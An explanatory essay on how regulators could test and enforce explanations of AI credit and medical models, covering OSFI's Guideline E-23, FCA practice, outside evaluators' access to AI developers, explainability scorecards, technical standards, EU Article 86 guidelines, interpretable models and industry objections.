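Few supervisors have rules this specific. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, will apply its new *Guideline E-23* to all models, including AI, from 1 May 2027. OSFI expects each institution to keep an inventory of all models with more than negligible risk, listing each model's version, data sources, approved uses and known limitations. The institution sets its own explainability requirements, which can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. People who didn't develop the model then review whether its outputs are "appropriately explainable".

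This should give OSFI better documents to inspect, but the guideline doesn't specify how to test an explanation or how faithful it has to be. A bank could probably comply with a written policy, an internal review and a Shapley chart made with a method that nobody has tested on a model with a known answer. Much will depend on what OSFI's examiners ask to see.

In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from supervision and from schemes such as AI Live Testing. Examples show firms what the regulator prefers without prescribing one method, but they are harder to enforce than a required test.

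Many rules also assume that an employee will catch the system's mistakes. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, have questioned this assumption. They suggested that keeping overall accountability in place matters more. Their doubts fit the experiments in which explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. A reviewer's signature on every refusal is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the score, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be much better evidence.

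The organisation that has to explain a decision may also lack the evidence to do so. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes decisions that pass through a chain of models, data sources and suppliers. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or the documents the system retrieved. Suppose our lender rents the language model that writes notes for its reviewers, and the supplier replaces that model in June. If the applicant complains in September about a refusal in May, the lender may be unable to reproduce the note.

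Canadian institutions told OSFI during its consultation that some suppliers refuse to share documentation. OSFI made no exception and expects each institution to get adequate documents. It also rejected a grace period for validating suppliers' updates after deployment, although institutions may allow limited uses before validation is complete. A large bank can press a supplier for documents by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but a small lender has less leverage and may have to choose a different product.

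Some AI developers have started to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, who publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

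These evaluators can see what a company's public documents may leave out, but they have no legal power and work on terms the company has accepted. They look mainly at the safety of the models, and a refused borrower would learn nothing about her own case from their reports. Placing examiners at a small lender would cost far too much, but it could make more sense at a credit agency whose scores hundreds of lenders use.

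### Reporting tests and setting standards

Lago and colleagues call their scorecard for medical devices an explainability card. One half describes the method, its intended users and task, its known failures, and how the developer validated it. The other half reports the test results. If a manufacturer left the row for usefulness blank, a regulator could see that immediately.

The card has no pass marks, because the right threshold depends on the application, so a manufacturer could complete it while reporting terrible results. The order of the tests is a bigger problem. To save clinicians' time, Lago and colleagues would test consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and run studies with clinicians only on explanations that pass. This could filter out a faithful explanation that exposes a bad model. For example, they describe a classifier that relies on patient information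 in the background of a scan. A heatmap that highlights this information is faithful and a regulator should see it, but it would score badly on plausibility. Testing faithfulness first, and treating a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model, would fix this with little extra work.

A card doesn't stop a firm from reporting only the method that makes it look best, but technical standards could. Hinns and colleagues want sectors such as banking to agree on the types of model, the counterfactual methods and the definition of a "smallest change". The standard would fix any random seeds in advance, so that a lender couldn't rerun the software until it got an answer it liked. It would also limit the search by number of steps instead of time, because a faster computer can find different explanations in the same minute.

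US credit rules already do some of this by naming two acceptable comparison groups. Our applicant's main reason still depended on which group the lender used, so a standard would have to specify one baseline to remove the lender's freedom to choose. A single baseline would suit some questions badly, and standards are slow to change. The experiments by Hinns and colleagues show that firms have too much freedom now, but didn't test whether a shared standard would help.

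### Guidelines and user testing

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) represents more than 40 national consumer groups. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for official guidelines on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC wants the guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions covered by the article without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short deadline. People could then use what they learned to complain to a market surveillance authority. If guidelines are not enough, BEUC wants the EU to consider clarifying the law itself.

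Explanations given without a request would help people who don't know they can ask, and better complaints would show authorities where to look. But BEUC also wants the explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and deployers have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. The guidelines could instead ask for facts that an authority can check later, such as the system's name and version, the date of its last validation and whether a reviewer could have changed the result.

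BEUC supports its proposal with court rulings but cites no tests of such explanations. The guidelines may also do little for borrowers if, as Górski argues, the Consumer Credit Directive governs credit scoring instead of Article 86.

Regulators could also require firms to test their explanations on people before using them. These tests would show when an accurate explanation doesn't help anyone, which neither a standard method nor access to the code would reveal. The FCA's experiment shows that a regulator can measure whether people notice wrong data in a credit decision. Tests with professionals are harder to require, because a small lender may have too few reviewers for a reliable result.

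A regulator could reduce the cost by testing a few standard letters itself and letting lenders use the best one. Each lender would then only have to show that it fills in the letter correctly. Tests of what reviewers see would still have to be run at the larger firms, with their own software and staff.

### Simpler models or better justifications

Interpretable models would make a regulator's work easier in a way that better explanations of complex models can't. With the loan formula, the lender could still choose a convenient baseline, but the regulator could recompute the result for every other baseline in minutes. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone unwilling to give firms this discretion has to forbid complex models. They know of no research, however, on how well interpretable models work when a firm wants to mislead.

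Hinns and colleagues note that many retail banks already use simple scorecards, out of habit rather than because the law requires it. If a rule made such models the default but allowed exceptions when a complex model was more accurate, the regulator would have to check that the lender had seriously tried to build a good simple model. Otherwise, a poor simple model would make any complex one look necessary.

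Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski likewise expects a bank that relies on a credit score to do more than cite the score. He calls this standard "justifiable AI".

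In our applicant's case, the lender would have to justify the points it gives for years in a job. It might write that borrowers with less than two years in their job have defaulted twice as often, so its lending policy treats this as a risk. She could reply that she has a permanent contract, but she would have much less to dispute if the lender gave her only an attribution of −20.

But the lender would write this justification after the decision, and could choose the reasons that sound most respectable. Bordt and colleagues' objection applies here too, and a regulator can't rerun an argument as it can a calculation. The lender should therefore have to name the factors the model used and defend each one in the justification. Górski's reading of the law allows for this because it includes both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

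Even a good justification wouldn't give the applicant everything she needs. Huang and Grote treat justification as a separate purpose from recourse and contestation because it concerns the use of the model as such. The lender could justify its policy on short service and still have the wrong figure for her debts.

Górski's argument is mainly legal. He cites studies in which lawyers found the output of explanation tools alien, but he didn't test whether borrowers do better with justifications. He suggests language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. A lender would still have to check each draft against the lending model.

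| Remedy | Gap it would narrow | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability card | Manufacturers don't report tests of their explanations | Low for tests by computer, high for studies with clinicians | A demonstration on 150 artificial images, without clinicians |
| Technical standards | Firms can choose a convenient explanation | Slow negotiations, and poor choices that are hard to undo | Experiments show how much freedom firms have, but not that standards reduce it |
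| Guidelines on Article 86 | People don't know they can ask, or can't use the answer to complain | More explanations and complaints to handle | Legal argument |
| Mandatory user testing | Accurate explanations may not help anyone | Recruiting participants, especially professionals | A large FCA experiment shows that such tests can detect differences between explanations |
| Interpretable models by default | Regulators can't easily check the reasons | Some accuracy in certain cases, and some secrecy | Small accuracy losses on many datasets, and a proof that limits on models expose some misreporting |
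| Legal justification | Technical reasons give people little to dispute | Staff time for each refusal | Legal argument and studies of lawyers, but no trial with borrowers |

### Industry's objections

Firms most often object to the burden of complying. They told OSFI that twelve months was too short to prepare and asked for three years. They also said that validating every model would be onerous for institutions that have hundreds. OSFI gave them more time and lets the effort depend on each model's risk, but kept its broad definition of a model. That seems a fair compromise, because a mistake in a tool that sorts internal email does much less harm than one in a credit score.

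A related objection is that existing rules, applied strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced AI models and could deprive banks of better tools for managing risk. According to a summary by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make this objection and propose scaling the required explainability to the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. An internal chatbot would then need less explainability than a system that affects customers. This is sensible for chatbots, but a lender that wants an exception for a credit decision should first have to show that the advanced model predicts better.

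Trade secrets are a stronger reason not to publish a model than not to show it to a regulator. Górski reports that European courts have generally let companies describe their data and main factors while withholding source code and exact parameters. An applicant rarely needs the code, and a regulator can inspect it in confidence. Inspection is harder when a lender bought its system and never had the code, because the regulator then has to get it from the supplier, which may be in another country and outside the regulator's powers.

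Running a thousand test applications takes far less staff time than reviewing a lender's whole codebase, and can show whether a lender's letter to an applicant is true and how the system treats different groups. A regulator with a small team could start with these tests and review the code only for lenders whose results it can't explain.
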